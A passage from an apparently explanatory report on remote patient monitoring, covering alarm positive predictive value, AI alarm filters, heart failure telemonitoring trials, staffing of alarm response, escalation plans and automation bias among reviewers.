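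A patient with COPD might have an oxygen saturation of about 90% on a good day. A nurse who checks his trend and dismisses each low-oxygen alarm is right to do so, because the alarm limit is set too high for him. A colleague who dismisses the same alarms without opening the chart may well be fatigued, but the log entries look the same. To tell the two apart, a service needs to know the reason for each override, how long the reviewer took, whether responses slow down as the alarm load rises, and what happened to the patients afterwards.

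### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

The share of alarms that prove true, the PPV, depends on the accuracy of the software and on prevalence, which is the share of readings or patient-days with a true event:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Positive predictive value is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. When events are rare, most alarms are false.

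*Clinical acuity and National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) of remotely monitored patients* gives a realistic prevalence of hospital admission. Of 2,533 patients on virtual wards in and around Bristol, 7% were admitted or readmitted to hospital, and the median stay on the virtual ward was 10 days, so roughly 0.7% of patients were admitted on any one day. Suppose a model predicts these admissions each morning with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Over 10,000 patient-days there are 70 admissions, of which the model flags 63. It also flags 993 of the 9,930 uneventful days, so 63 of its 1,056 flags are correct, a PPV of 6%.

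Perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV only to 6.6%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would cut the false alarms to 99 and raise the PPV to 39%. A buyer worried about alarm load should therefore ask first about specificity, and about the unit of time the vendor used to calculate it. Software that tests a patient's readings once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, so even a specificity of 99.5% per minute means about seven minutes of false alarms per patient per day.

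Even a small percentage of alarming readings can add up to a large number. In the hospital study *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration*, monitoring software rated 0.5% of the measured minutes as alarming, which came to nearly 52,000 minutes among 1,529 ward patients. Of those patients, 68 died or needed intensive care or emergency surgery.

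Vendors can make such figures easier to compare by counting alarms per patient per day and treating repeated signals within a few hours as one alarm. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, an intensive care study, counts at most one alarm in each eight-hour block. It also reports the "number needed to evaluate", which is 1 divided by the PPV. With a PPV of 6%, staff have to check about 17 alarms to find a true one.

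### Three alarm systems in one hospital-at-home programme

*The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compares three ways of raising alarms in the same 526 acutely ill hospital-at-home patients, whose median age was 71. Researchers retrospectively reviewed the patients' continuous readings under the ethics board of Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group. Biofourmis, which makes wearable monitors, funded the work.

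One alarm used fixed thresholds that clinical teams had set for heart rate, breathing rate and falls. The machine-learning alarm flagged unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing rate and activity, and was not trained on examples labelled as deterioration. The third alarm used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The researchers counted an alarm as useful if the health record showed a change in clinical management.

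The reported alarm rates per patient-hour were 0.132 for the fixed thresholds, 0.032 for machine learning and 0.005 for NEWS. Fifty patients monitored for 24 hours make 1,200 patient-hours, so these rates would produce about 158, 38 and 6 alarms a day, respectively.

| | Alarms | PPV | Useful alarms | Alarms checked for each useful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 158 | 7.3% | 12 | 14 |
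| Machine learning | 38 | 18.1% | 7 | 6 |
| NEWS | 6 | 24.7% | 1.5 | 4 |

The systems that raise fewer alarms have a better PPV, but they also raise fewer useful alarms. Replacing the fixed thresholds with machine learning would remove about 115 useless alarms a day and nearly five useful ones, a ratio of 25 to 1. Replacing machine learning with NEWS would remove another 27 useless alarms a day and five or six useful ones, a ratio of about 5 to 1. If each lost useful alarm meant a missed deterioration, a service that considers one missed deterioration as bad as 50 unnecessary phone calls would keep the fixed thresholds.

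That conclusion assumes that staff open all 158 alarms. If they are overloaded and open only half, more or less at random, they see about six useful alarms, fewer than the seven they would see by opening all 38 from the machine-learning system. They would have to open about 60% of the 158 to see seven. Whether the noisier system is safer therefore depends on how staff respond to its alarm load, which a service can measure on its own dashboard.

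The number of useful alarms also differs from the number of patients helped, because several alarms may mark one event. Twelve useful alarms might come from four deteriorating patients who each triggered three, and a system that raised seven might have detected all four patients or missed two. Before accepting a quieter system, a service should check how many events triggered at least one alarm.

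The definition of "useful" creates another difficulty, because staff can change a patient's treatment in response to an alarm only if they see it. If the clinical teams were using the fixed thresholds at the time, those alarms prompted some of the treatment changes, which would make the fixed thresholds look better in the comparison than they are. An alarm for a patient who really was deteriorating would also count as useless if nobody acted on it.

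The researchers also tested how well each method identified safety events, grouped into one combined measure, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (auROC). This is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen case with an event above a randomly chosen case without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The fixed thresholds scored 0.557, NEWS 0.578 and machine learning 0.656. Even machine learning would order about one pair in three wrongly, so none of the methods is good enough for staff to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that a patient is safe.

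NEWS may have produced few alerts partly because it also requires blood pressure, temperature and a check for confusion, which a sensor on the arm or chest doesn't continuously supply. But *A service evaluation of virtual wards in Cornwall, UK* (Lyndon, Viney and Slade, 2025) describes another service, which fed data from continuous monitoring into NEWS2, the current version of the score. Clinicians there found that the scores worried them unnecessarily, and one said their patients would never be a "cohort of average adults". For safety reasons, the organisation would not give up NEWS2, so it ended the continuous-monitoring pilot after a few weeks. In the Bristol data, NEWS2 also predicted hospital admission poorly.

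### AI filtering of implanted heart monitors

AI can also reduce the load by hiding alarms that another device has raised. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) studied such a filter at four hospitals in Scotland. The 445 patients had an implantable loop recorder, a small device under the skin that monitors the heart rhythm for up to three years. Nearly all had received it because of unexplained fainting.

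The filter, Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI, examines episodes that the recorder has labelled as atrial fibrillation or a pause in the heartbeat. It hides those it classifies as false and passes on those it classifies as true or uncertain. Some episodes bypass it, including atrial fibrillation lasting more than an hour and episodes that coincide with symptoms.

Alexander and colleagues compared the 12 months before the hospitals switched the filter on with the 12 months after. The number of alarms that staff reviewed fell 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. In the second period the filter suppressed 1,007 alarms, 29% of those that would have reached staff without it. The paper's abstract gives the overall fall as 29%, which appears to be a mix-up of the two figures.

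The filter accounts for about 57% of the fall in reviewed alarms. The recorders produced 3,516 alarms, of which 2,509 were reviewed and 1,007 were suppressed. That total was 745 lower than the year before, so something else must account for the rest of the fall.

Without a control group, the study can't show what that was. There are several candidates:

- About 7% of patients produced more than 90% of the alarms. New device settings or a treated arrhythmia in a few of these thirty or so people could shift the total.
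- One hospital contributed two-thirds of the fall. At another, the number of reviewed alarms rose from 112 to 147 although the filter was on.
- The monitoring connection failed intermittently for 104 patients, and a disconnected recorder sends no alarms.
- The hospitals switched the filter on in May 2025 and the article appeared in April 2026, so a full 12 months can't have passed. A shorter second period would by itself lower the count.

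The filter hid 1,007 alarms, but the study does not show that they were all false. Alexander and colleagues did not assess clinical outcomes, and they report no check of the suppressed alarms. If only 1% were real, staff missed about ten episodes. For someone who keeps fainting, a missed pause could be the diagnosis the recorder was there to find. The bypass rules reduce this risk, and earlier validation studies that Alexander and colleagues cite found that the filter kept its sensitivity, but those studies can't show what it missed in these patients.

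*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes an earlier real-world study that found 58% fewer alarms needing no action with the same algorithm than with conventional recorders. This doesn't contradict the 29% in Scotland, where the total also included alarms that the filter correctly passed on.

Reddy and colleagues object that labelling doubtful alarms but still displaying them all, as a cautious hospital might prefer, would sacrifice most of the time saved. Reading a regular sample of the suppressed alarms would take much less time. Because the alarms are concentrated in so few patients, staff could also save time by first checking those patients' signal quality and device settings, which might remove many false alarms without hiding anything.

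### Limits, delays and combined signals

Zahradka and colleagues show how much the alarm load depends on settings. They replayed recordings from 76 patients in six hospital-at-home programmes under three sets of alarm rules, while varying how often the software read the data and over how long it averaged them. Of the 3,270 four-hour blocks in the recordings, between 65 (2%) and 3,113 (95%) contained an alarm, depending on the settings. All the authors worked for Current Health, which makes the monitoring system. Their data did not include clinical outcomes, so the study can't show which settings would have missed a deterioration.

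Setting a limit close to normal values adds many alarms. The typical patient in these recordings took about 19 breaths a minute, and an alarm at more than 20 breaths produced more than twice as many alarm blocks as one at 25. Raising the oxygen saturation limit from 91% to 92% increased the number of alarm blocks by about a third.

A delay makes the software wait to see whether an abnormal reading lasts. Sigvardt and colleagues made the wait shorter for more dangerous values:

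| Oxygen saturation | Time before the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 92% or lower | 60 minutes |
| 88% or lower | 10 minutes |
| 85% or lower | 5 minutes |
| 80% or lower | 1 minute |

With similar rules for the other vital signs, the median load fell from 74 alarms per patient per day to five. Removing faulty readings without adding delays reduced it only to 67, so detectable sensor faults caused only a small share of the alarms.

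The filtering also removed alarms from patients who came to harm. Three patients had a serious adverse event while wearing the sensors or within a day of taking them off. In the 24 hours before the event, they set off 17, 22 and 34 unfiltered alarms, which filtering would have cut to 0, 3 and 8. Three events are far too few to estimate sensitivity, as Sigvardt and colleagues acknowledge. But all three patients had fewer unfiltered alarms than the median of 74, perhaps because some had less monitoring in those hours, so a reviewer who prioritised patients by alarm count would have looked at others first.

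A service should add the software's delay to its own response time. If the software waits an hour before reporting an oxygen level of 91% and the nurse opens the alarm 40 minutes later, the patient waits an hour and 40 minutes. That may be acceptable for someone recovering from a urinary infection but not for someone whose pneumonia is getting worse.

Software that combines signals raises an alarm only if two or more readings are abnormal at the same time. Zahradka and colleagues describe a patient whose oxygen saturation was usually about 93%. With readings averaged over an hour, an oxygen limit of 92% gave 3.1 alarms a day. A rule that required both an oxygen level below 90% and more than 25 breaths a minute gave 0.2 a day, or about two in a ten-day stay. But this rule does not raise an alarm if oxygen falls while breathing slows, as can happen after too much opioid medication, so a service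 would need a separate rule for that. Combined rules also need all their sensors to be working at the same time.

Few alarms may mean that the device recorded little data. Another patient in the same study had a median recorded oxygen saturation of 79%, which would be an emergency if real, but set off no alarm under any rule that used a one-hour average. This patient wore the device only a fifth of the time, and probably wore it incorrectly. Any service that raises its limits or lengthens its averages therefore also needs an alarm for missing data, and has to count those alarms in the load.

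### Personal baselines and separate thresholds by risk

A limit based on the patient's own normal values would spare the man with COPD his daily low-oxygen alarms. Sigvardt and colleagues cite a study of 60 surgical patients in which such adaptive limits reduced false alarms without losing sensitivity. The simple baseline method in the Sentinel study did far worse.

Software that keeps updating a patient's baseline can miss a gradual change. Suppose it compares each morning's weight with the average of the previous seven days and raises an alarm at a difference of 1.5 kg. If a heart failure patient gains 200 g a day, her weight is never more than 0.8 kg above that average. After 20 days she has gained 4 kg without an alarm, because the baseline has risen with her weight. A clinician can prevent this by setting a fixed reference weight when the patient is free of excess fluid, and changing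 it only after an assessment.

Services can set separate alarm thresholds by risk because an alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) depends on prevalence. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, an alarm has a PPV of about 22% for patients with a 3% daily risk of admission, but under 3% for patients with a 0.3% risk. A service could use sensitive limits in the first week after discharge and less sensitive ones once a patient has been stable for some time. It would miss more of the rare deteriorations among stable patients, and should record its decision to accept this.

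Some low-risk patients may not need continuous monitoring. In *Feasibility, safety and outcomes of a virtual ward with remote monitoring*, patients waiting at home for urgent heart bypass surgery answered daily questions about their symptoms. Their 955 submissions produced 65 red alerts, few enough for a clinician to review each one the same day. Nine of the 128 patients had their surgery brought forward, and no patient had a major cardiac event before the operation. But the team had selected these patients carefully, and the group was too small to rule out a 2% rate of such events.

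### Choosing the threshold and deciding who may change it

A service can work out how many alarms its staff have time to check properly, then choose the most sensitive settings that stay within that number. The intensive care study of cardiac arrest compares prediction systems in this way, by how many events each catches when all are allowed the same number of alarms. With 50 patients and a limit of 40 alarms a day, the machine-learning alarm from the hospital-at-home study would just stay within the limit, while the fixed thresholds would exceed it four times over.

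Alarm settings shouldn't be chosen only to match the number of alarms staff can review. If the settings that match it miss more deteriorations than the service is willing to accept, the service needs more reviewers or fewer patients. Raising the alarm limits until the dashboard looks manageable would only move the risk from staff to patients, who, unlike staff, don't know about it and so can't complain.

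Someone also has to be able to adjust the settings for individual patients. The nurse who phones a patient every week often knows best which alarms are pointless, but she also benefits most from silencing them. Sigvardt and colleagues warn that caregivers' biases can influence individual limits, and that these limits need to be recalibrated continually, with transparency about how people adjust them.

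One workable arrangement lets any nurse make a patient's alarms more sensitive immediately, but requires a second clinician's approval to make them less sensitive. Staff would record a reason and an expiry date for each relaxed limit, so that a change made for a chest infection in March doesn't still apply in June. The clinical lead would be responsible for the programme's default settings and would agree changes with the people who read the alarms. The contract would forbid the vendor from changing the defaults without notice.

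Before changing a default, the service can replay old recordings under the new setting, as Zahradka and colleagues did. With their data, they could measure only the change in workload. A service that knows which of its past patients deteriorated can also check whether the new setting would still have raised an alarm for each of them and, if so, how much later.

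## Staffing the response and fixing its deadlines

Even a well-chosen alarm does not help a patient until someone reads it, decides what it means and changes her care. If the woman with heart failure sets off an alarm on Friday evening and the first person allowed to raise her diuretic dose comes in on Monday morning, her deterioration goes untreated for two and a half days after the software detects it. Three large heart failure trials give some idea of how much the response matters, because all three collected daily readings at home but organised the staff who handled them very differently.

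### Who answered in Tele-HF, BEAT-HF and TIM-HF2

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) describes Tele-HF, in which patients phoned an automated system every day and entered their weight and symptoms on the keypad. Certain answers flagged the patient. Coordinators at 33 American cardiology practices checked the answers every weekday except holidays, so a patient flagged on a Friday night could wait until Monday. Each practice had to contact its flagged patients and document what it did. Its cardiologists could change a patient's medication or arrange an office visit.

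The BEAT-HF trial added more human contact. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients* (Ong, Romano and colleagues, 2016) describes a central call centre where registered nurses checked the data daily, phoned patients whose readings had crossed a limit, and made nine scheduled coaching calls to each patient. The nurses could notify the patient's doctor or send the patient to an emergency department. The paper does not list changing prescriptions among their powers, and the call centre was not directly integrated with the practices that treated the patients.

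The trial's protocol, *A remote monitoring and telephone nurse coaching intervention to reduce readmissions* (Black, Romano and colleagues, 2014), specified when a nurse had to send the doctor an urgent alert. One trigger was a weight gain of more than 3 pounds (1.4 kg) in a day or 6 pounds (2.7 kg) in a week, together with symptoms. The woman who gained 1.6 kg over five days would probably have stayed below these limits, but waking up short of breath would have triggered an alert by itself.

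TIM-HF2 ran from a telemedical centre at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Koehler, Koehler and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* that four physicians and five nurses worked there full time, covering 8am to 4pm every day. From 4pm to 8am, one physician was on call at the centre and another at home. The centre could change a patient's medication, arrange an assessment by a local doctor or admit the patient to hospital. Patients had a mobile phone to call the centre in an emergency.

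In the TIM-HF2 trial, software used fixed rules to rank patients by priority. The ranking set only the order of review, and physicians and nurses looked at every patient's incoming data, according to *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation*, a later analysis of the trial.

| | Tele-HF | BEAT-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,653 in the US, median age 61 | 1,437 in California, median age 73 | 1,538 in Germany, mean age 70 |
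| Who reviewed the data | Coordinators and cardiologists at each practice | Nurses in a call centre | Physicians and nurses in a telemedical centre |
| When | Weekdays except holidays | Daily | Daily, with a physician on call at night |
| Could the reviewing team change medication? | Yes, the cardiologists | Not a listed power | Yes |
| Main result, monitoring v usual care | 52.3% v 51.5% readmitted or dead within 180 days | 50.8% v 49.2% readmitted within 180 days | 17.8 v 24.2 days a year lost to death or unplanned cardiovascular admissions |
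| Deaths, monitoring v usual care | 11.1% v 11.4% within 180 days | 14.0% v 15.8% within 180 days | 8% v 12% within about 13 months |

Only TIM-HF2 improved its main outcome. In the monitored group 61 patients died, compared with 89 in usual care. The hazard ratio was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.96), so the death rate was about 30% lower, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 50%.

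The mortality result is also less certain than it looks. In the monitored group, 37 patients left early, compared with 15 in usual care. When Koehler and colleagues counted all deaths in both groups up to day 393, including those among patients who had left, the ratio was 0.74, with an interval of 0.54 to 1.02 that just included no effect. Days lost to unplanned cardiovascular admissions alone did not differ significantly between the groups. On this trial's evidence, a real benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

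Public money funded all three trials, and BEAT-HF also had grants from private foundations. The companies that supplied the monitoring systems for Tele-HF and BEAT-HF had no role in the analysis. Several German companies helped develop the TIM-HF2 system in a public-private partnership.

Koehler and colleagues also reported that staff reviewed patients' cases 38,694 times and changed medication 3,546 times, or about once in every 11 reviews. Staff sent patients to an emergency department 30 times and initiated 70 unplanned hospital admissions. Koehler and colleagues think timely changes to diuretics and other heart failure drugs produced much of the benefit, but the trial did not test this separately.

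### Why the trials can't prove that staffing made the difference

Fast review and the authority to change treatment do not fully explain the results. Tele-HF had doctors who could change treatment but no weekend review, BEAT-HF had daily review by nurses who had to go through an outside doctor, and TIM-HF2 had both fast review and authority. But TIM-HF, an earlier trial by the same German group, also had both and did not reduce mortality. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, a review of the programme's history, describes a centre with heart failure specialists and nurses around the clock in both TIM-HF and TIM-HF2.

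For TIM-HF2, the group chose patients who resembled those who had seemed to benefit in the first trial. They had been in hospital for heart failure within the past year and did not have major depression. The choice of patients may therefore explain as much as the staffing does. The three trials in the table also differed in other ways:

- In TIM-HF2, 97% of monitored patients sent their data on at least 70% of days. In BEAT-HF, only 55% sent data on more than half of the first 30 days. In Tele-HF, 14% never used the system at all.
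- TIM-HF2 also collected an ECG and oxygen levels every day, and a blood test every three months helped the centre identify high-risk patients.
- Tele-HF and BEAT-HF enrolled patients during or soon after a hospital stay. TIM-HF2 patients had been home for about three months on average, and 92% took beta-blockers, a standard heart failure drug, compared with 79% in Tele-HF.
- The Californian hospitals were already working to prevent readmissions because Medicare was about to penalise high rates, so usual care there may have been hard to improve on.
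- A trial that counts readmissions treats an early two-day admission as a failure, even if it prevents a two-week one. TIM-HF2 counted days lost, partly for this reason.

Randomisation makes the two groups within a trial comparable, but it does not make patients in Berlin comparable with those in Los Angeles. None of these trials isolated the effect of staffing, which would require giving similar patients the same sensors and software and varying only who answers and when.

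Kim and colleagues, who developed the Sentinel agent, attribute the failures to more data than staff could handle. The published counts don't support this well. Tele-HF produced 29,163 flags, about 880 per practice. Enrolment ran from 2006 to 2009, so the average practice had fewer than two per working day. BEAT-HF produced 18,531 readings over the limits in about two and a half years, roughly 21 a day for the whole call centre. Some days were probably busier, but at five minutes each, 21 readings take less than two hours. Ong and colleagues suggest instead that daily weight and symptoms may give too little warning, and that too few patients kept up the monitoring.

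Later evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which mortality was lowest when staff intervened within a day of a change in vital signs. This is an association across different programmes, so it has the same weakness as the comparison above. *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network (sekTOR-HF) for Patients with Heart Failure* reports no reduction in mortality over 33 months in a newer German programme that monitored patients for 12 months. It adds that the benefit in TIM-HF2 was no longer detectable a year after monitoring stopped. The benefit may have depended on continuing attention, or the original effect may have been partly chance.

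TIM-HF2 therefore supports only the whole package it tested. A service that buys ranking software but leaves out the weekend shift and the doctors can't cite it as evidence that its patients will live longer.

The programme was also expensive, because each clinician covered few patients. NIHR's *telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, a British appraisal, called the results persuasive but the programme likely to be costly. The 765 monitored patients took part for about a year each, spread over nearly five years, so the centre averaged roughly 160 trial patients at a time, or about 18 for each full-time physician or nurse on the day staff.

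Meda and Brennan-Davies point to a model at the US Veterans Health Administration that relies less on doctors. Nurses coordinated the care, and doctors stepped in only when readings crossed a threshold. They cite evaluations that found about 41% fewer admissions and 70% fewer days in hospital, but they don't say what the evaluations compared these patients with. The figures therefore can't show that this model works as well as the Berlin centre.

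### Turning alarms into working hours

Before the first patient enrols, a service can calculate the staff time it needs. In the American hospital-at-home comparison of alarm systems, fixed thresholds would produce about 158 alarms a day for 50 patients, and machine learning about 38. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, fixed thresholds would require about 13 hours of work a day and machine learning about three.

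Total hours are only part of the problem, because alarms don't wait for each other. If they arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, the chance that at least one more arrives during a review of t minutes is

1 − e^(−λt)

For 158 alarms a day, λ is 158 ÷ 1,440, or about 0.11 per minute, so the chance of at least one alarm arriving in a five-minute period is 42%. For 38 alarms a day, it is 12%. The next table shows how strongly this chance depends on the time per alarm.

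| Minutes per alarm | 158 alarms: hours of work a day | 158 alarms: chance of another during a review | 38 alarms: hours of work a day | 38 alarms: chance of another during a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 20% | 1.3 | 5% |
| 5 | 13.2 | 42% | 3.2 | 12% |
| 10 | 26.3 | 67% | 6.3 | 23% |

The nurse needed ten minutes to check a doubtful "low risk" label properly. At that rate, 158 alarms a day would take more than 26 hours to review, so one reviewer at a time could not keep up, even with the desk staffed around the clock.

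Five minutes is only an assumption, so a service should time its own reviews, including unanswered calls, second attempts and notes. It should put this time in the rota. In a study that Meda and Brennan-Davies cite, many doctors worked extra hours to review monitoring data. When they tried to review it during the working day, they lost focus on the patient they were seeing.

The formula is also optimistic, because in practice alarms come in clusters. Patients who weigh themselves before breakfast send their readings within the same two hours, and a loose sensor can set off ten alarms in a row. A service that already has data should plan for its busiest hour rather than its average hour.

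### Nights, weekends and a second reviewer

Suppose the service has one nurse at the desk from 8am to 8pm every day, alarms arrive evenly around the clock, and each takes five minutes to handle. With 38 alarms a day, the nurse finds 19 waiting in the morning and clears them by about 10am while also handling new ones. With 158 a day, she finds 79 waiting on the first morning. Each day then brings just over 13 hours of work for her 12-hour shift, so the backlog grows by more than an hour a day.

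Closing for the weekend makes this worse. Between 5pm on Friday and 8am on Monday, the quieter system produces about 100 alarms, or more than eight hours of work. The noisier one produces about 415, or nearly 35 hours of work. Ranking the alarms helps the nurse find the most urgent cases on Monday morning, but a patient whose alarm came in on Friday night has still waited 60 hours.

The cost of covering nights depends mostly on the number of hours, because someone has to be there even when nothing happens. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week. A nurse on a 37.5-hour contract may be available for about 30 hours after holidays, sickness and training, so the desk needs between five and six nurses. Yet reviewing 38 alarms a day takes only about 22 hours a week. A small service will find it hard to justify that many nurses and may share its night cover with other services,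 or give the night nurse other work she can interrupt.

A cheaper arrangement sends only the most serious alarms to an on-call doctor and leaves the rest until morning. The software's ranking then matters far more at night than by day, because a deteriorating patient whom it ranks too low will wait until 8am. The service should therefore use a more sensitive threshold for night-time calls than it would if someone were reading the whole list.

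A single reviewer is most likely to leave an alarm waiting when another case takes a long time. While a nurse spends 30 minutes calming a breathless patient and arranging an ambulance, the chance that another alarm arrives is 96% with the noisier system (158 alarms a day) and 55% with the quieter one (38 a day). The service needs a second nurse on the same shift with the noisier system, but with the quieter one, a colleague who does other work may be enough, as long as unopened alarms reach that colleague automatically. At the TIM-HF2 centre, the physician on call at home provided similar backup at night.

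### Rules on staffing and response

AI law does not set these numbers, but professional guidance, payment rules and service standards regulate some of the human work. They use different measures, such as staff, minutes, opening hours or time to arrival, and few cover the whole path from alarm to treatment.

The *2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS Expert Consensus Statement on Practical Management* is the main professional guidance for implanted heart devices, and it covers staffing and workflows in remote clinics. The Heart Rhythm Society (HRS) wrote it with three other societies of heart rhythm specialists. It is not legally binding, but it is written for hospital administrators as well as clinicians, so a head nurse can use it to argue for more staff.

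Such clinics can receive very different numbers of alarms even when they have the same number of patients, though staffing advice is often given as a number of staff per 1,000 patients. Meda and Brennan-Davies cite a study of more than 26,000 patients whose implanted devices sent 205,804 transmissions in 12 months, including 82,797 alerts. For every 1,000 patients, that is about 7,900 transmissions and 3,200 alerts a year. At an assumed ten minutes per transmission, reviewing them would take about 1,300 hours, or most of one full-time nurse's year. But the Scottish patients with loop recorders set off nearly ten alarms each in the year before their hospitals switched on the AI filter, about three times the alert rate in that study. A clinic with many loop recorders should calculate its own load before it adopts a general ratio.

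Medicare's billing codes for remote monitoring pay for staff time over a calendar month, and the management codes require live contact with the patient. CMS revises the codes and their requirements annually, so a clinic should check the required minutes for the year in which it bills. These rules pay for contact without ensuring that it is prompt. A nurse's scheduled call on the 3rd can qualify the clinic for the month's payment even if an alarm from the 20th goes unread until the next day.

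Germany has made telemonitoring part of standard care for heart failure. Its rules divide the work between a telemedical centre, which reviews the data, and the patient's own doctor, who remains responsible for treatment. A finding may have to pass from one organisation to the other before the patient's medication changes, which is closer to the arrangement in BEAT-HF than in TIM-HF2. Their agreement should therefore cover what the centre does if the practice has closed for the day. France also attaches organisational requirements to its payments for telemonitoring. In both countries, a service should base its rota on the current national rules for its patients' condition, because the rules for one disease may not apply to another.

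Hospital at home has a clearer limit, because the United States requires emergency personnel to get to the home within 30 minutes. If the hospital counts from the alarm, this restricts how long the reviewer can take. If the crew needs 20 minutes to drive there, ten remain for someone to open the alarm, speak to the patient and send the crew. A ten-minute delay in the software would use up all that time.

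The daytime staffing requirement for English virtual wards ends at 8pm, and another service often takes over then. The ward needs to agree with that service on who receives an alarm at 3am, whether that person can see the dashboard, and how they find out the patient's usual oxygen level.

### A model escalation plan

A written escalation plan turns this into instructions for a particular shift. The example below is for 50 heart failure patients at home, with two nurses on duty from 8am to 8pm every day and two doctors sharing on-call duty overnight. Nobody has tested these deadlines in a trial, and a service with sicker patients would need shorter ones.

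| Alarm | Reviewer | Deadline | Deputy | What the reviewer may do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, such as fainting or an oxygen level of 80% | First nurse; first on-call doctor at night | Open within 5 minutes, reach the patient within 15 | Second nurse or second doctor, after 5 minutes | Send an ambulance, even if the patient doesn't answer |
| Urgent, such as new breathlessness at night or 1.6 kg gained in five days | First nurse | Call within 4 staffed hours, treatment decision the same day | Second nurse, after 2 hours | Change the diuretic within written limits; refer the patient to a doctor whatever the software's rating |
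| Routine, such as blood pressure slightly above target | The patient's usual nurse | 3 working days | The nurse covering for leave | Ask for repeat readings or book an appointment |
| No readings received | First nurse | Contact within 24 hours | Second nurse, at the next handover | Ask a relative or carer to check on the patient |

The real plan should have a name and phone number for every role on every shift. If it lists only "the clinical team", no particular person is responsible for responding, and two nurses who both see an alarm may each assume that the other has taken it.

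The deadlines start when the reading reaches the server, so software delays count. The emergency deadline is stricter than the 60 minutes in the Sentinel study. The 24-hour deadline for missing readings matches TIM-HF2, whose staff contacted every patient within a day of a missed transmission. That would be far too long for someone on a virtual ward with continuous oxygen monitoring.

The system should call the deputy automatically. If the first nurse has to notice that she is late and ask for help, the arrangement will fail when she is busiest. An alarm should also stay on everyone's list until someone records what they did about it. Otherwise it may disappear when a nurse opens it, gets no answer from the patient and turns to another case.

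The last column matters as much as the deadlines, because a nurse who reaches the patient in ten minutes may still have to wait for a doctor's signature to change the diuretic. If nurses may not change doses themselves, the plan should name a doctor who will decide the same day and a second doctor for when the first is in surgery or on holiday. At 8pm the nurses should phone the on-call doctor to hand over open cases, including any patient who has no alarm but whom they are worried about.

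Patients need to know the hours too. The harm that Chaudhry and colleagues mainly expected from Tele-HF was that patients would put off seeking urgent care because they believed their data would immediately alert a clinician. They therefore told patients to contact their clinicians directly with urgent concerns. In the example service, a card next to the scale could tell patients:

- Nurses look at your readings between 8am and 8pm. They may take up to four hours to call you.
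- At night, only readings that suggest an emergency reach a doctor. Nobody reads your other readings or messages until morning.
- If you have chest pain, faint or struggle to breathe, call an ambulance. Don't take a reading first, and don't wait for us to call.
- If you haven't heard from us, that doesn't mean your readings are fine.

Before the service changes its hours, including over public holidays, it should update the card and check that patients have understood it. The nurses in BEAT-HF used "teach-back", in which patients explain the instructions in their own words. A nurse could ask the woman with heart failure what she would do if she woke up at 3am unable to catch her breath. If she says she would step on the scale and wait for the phone to ring, the nurse needs to explain the instructions again.

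## Keeping reviewers from deferring to the AI

The escalation plan lets a nurse refer a patient to a doctor regardless of the software's rating, but she will do so only if she notices that the rating is wrong. Automation bias makes her less likely to notice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong AI advice despite contradictory information, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt.

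### Why silence is harder to question than an alarm

Monitoring systems raise no alarm for most readings. In the earlier example of 1,000 daily readings, the software raised no alarm for 884, two of which came from patients who were getting worse. It was therefore right 99.8% of the time when it raised no alarm, but only 16% of the time when it raised one.

A nurse who learns from experience will come to doubt alarms and to assume that patients without one are stable. Both habits make sense on average. But on the same morning, she may dismiss a correct weight alarm because the last twelve were false (alarm fatigue) and skip a deteriorating patient because the AI raised no alarm (automation bias). Skipped patients are the harder problem because, unlike dismissed alarms, they leave almost no record that someone can check later.

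Nurses have told Scientific American about pressure to obey alerts and about frequent false alarms, though these are individual accounts from hospitals. The charge nurse in Nevada wanted her colleague to obey a sepsis alert. At UC Davis Health, Melissa Beebe often followed up a wearable sensor's alarms and found nothing wrong, and the hospital decided not to adopt the device after a pilot. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. His hospital requires staff to check each one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk.

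The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 57 studies, 10 of which described over-reliance or related biases. Other studies reported that clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust in the AI after seeing it make a mistake, even though its performance was still within the expected range. Telling monitoring staff to trust the AI less is therefore poor advice. It might persuade a nurse to open more charts that have no alarm, but it could also lead her to dismiss more correct alarms.

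### What Danish dispatchers did with correct alerts

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people act on an AI's correct alarms. From September 2018 to December 2019, software analyzed emergency calls answered by nurses and paramedics in Copenhagen, estimating every second the likelihood that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When it identified a suspected arrest, it either displayed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or only logged the suspicion, at random.

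Among the 169,049 calls the software processed, 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest that no ambulance crew had witnessed. The software detected 85.0% of these arrests, and the dispatchers detected 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the arrests the software flagged were real, compared with 55.8% of those the dispatchers flagged.

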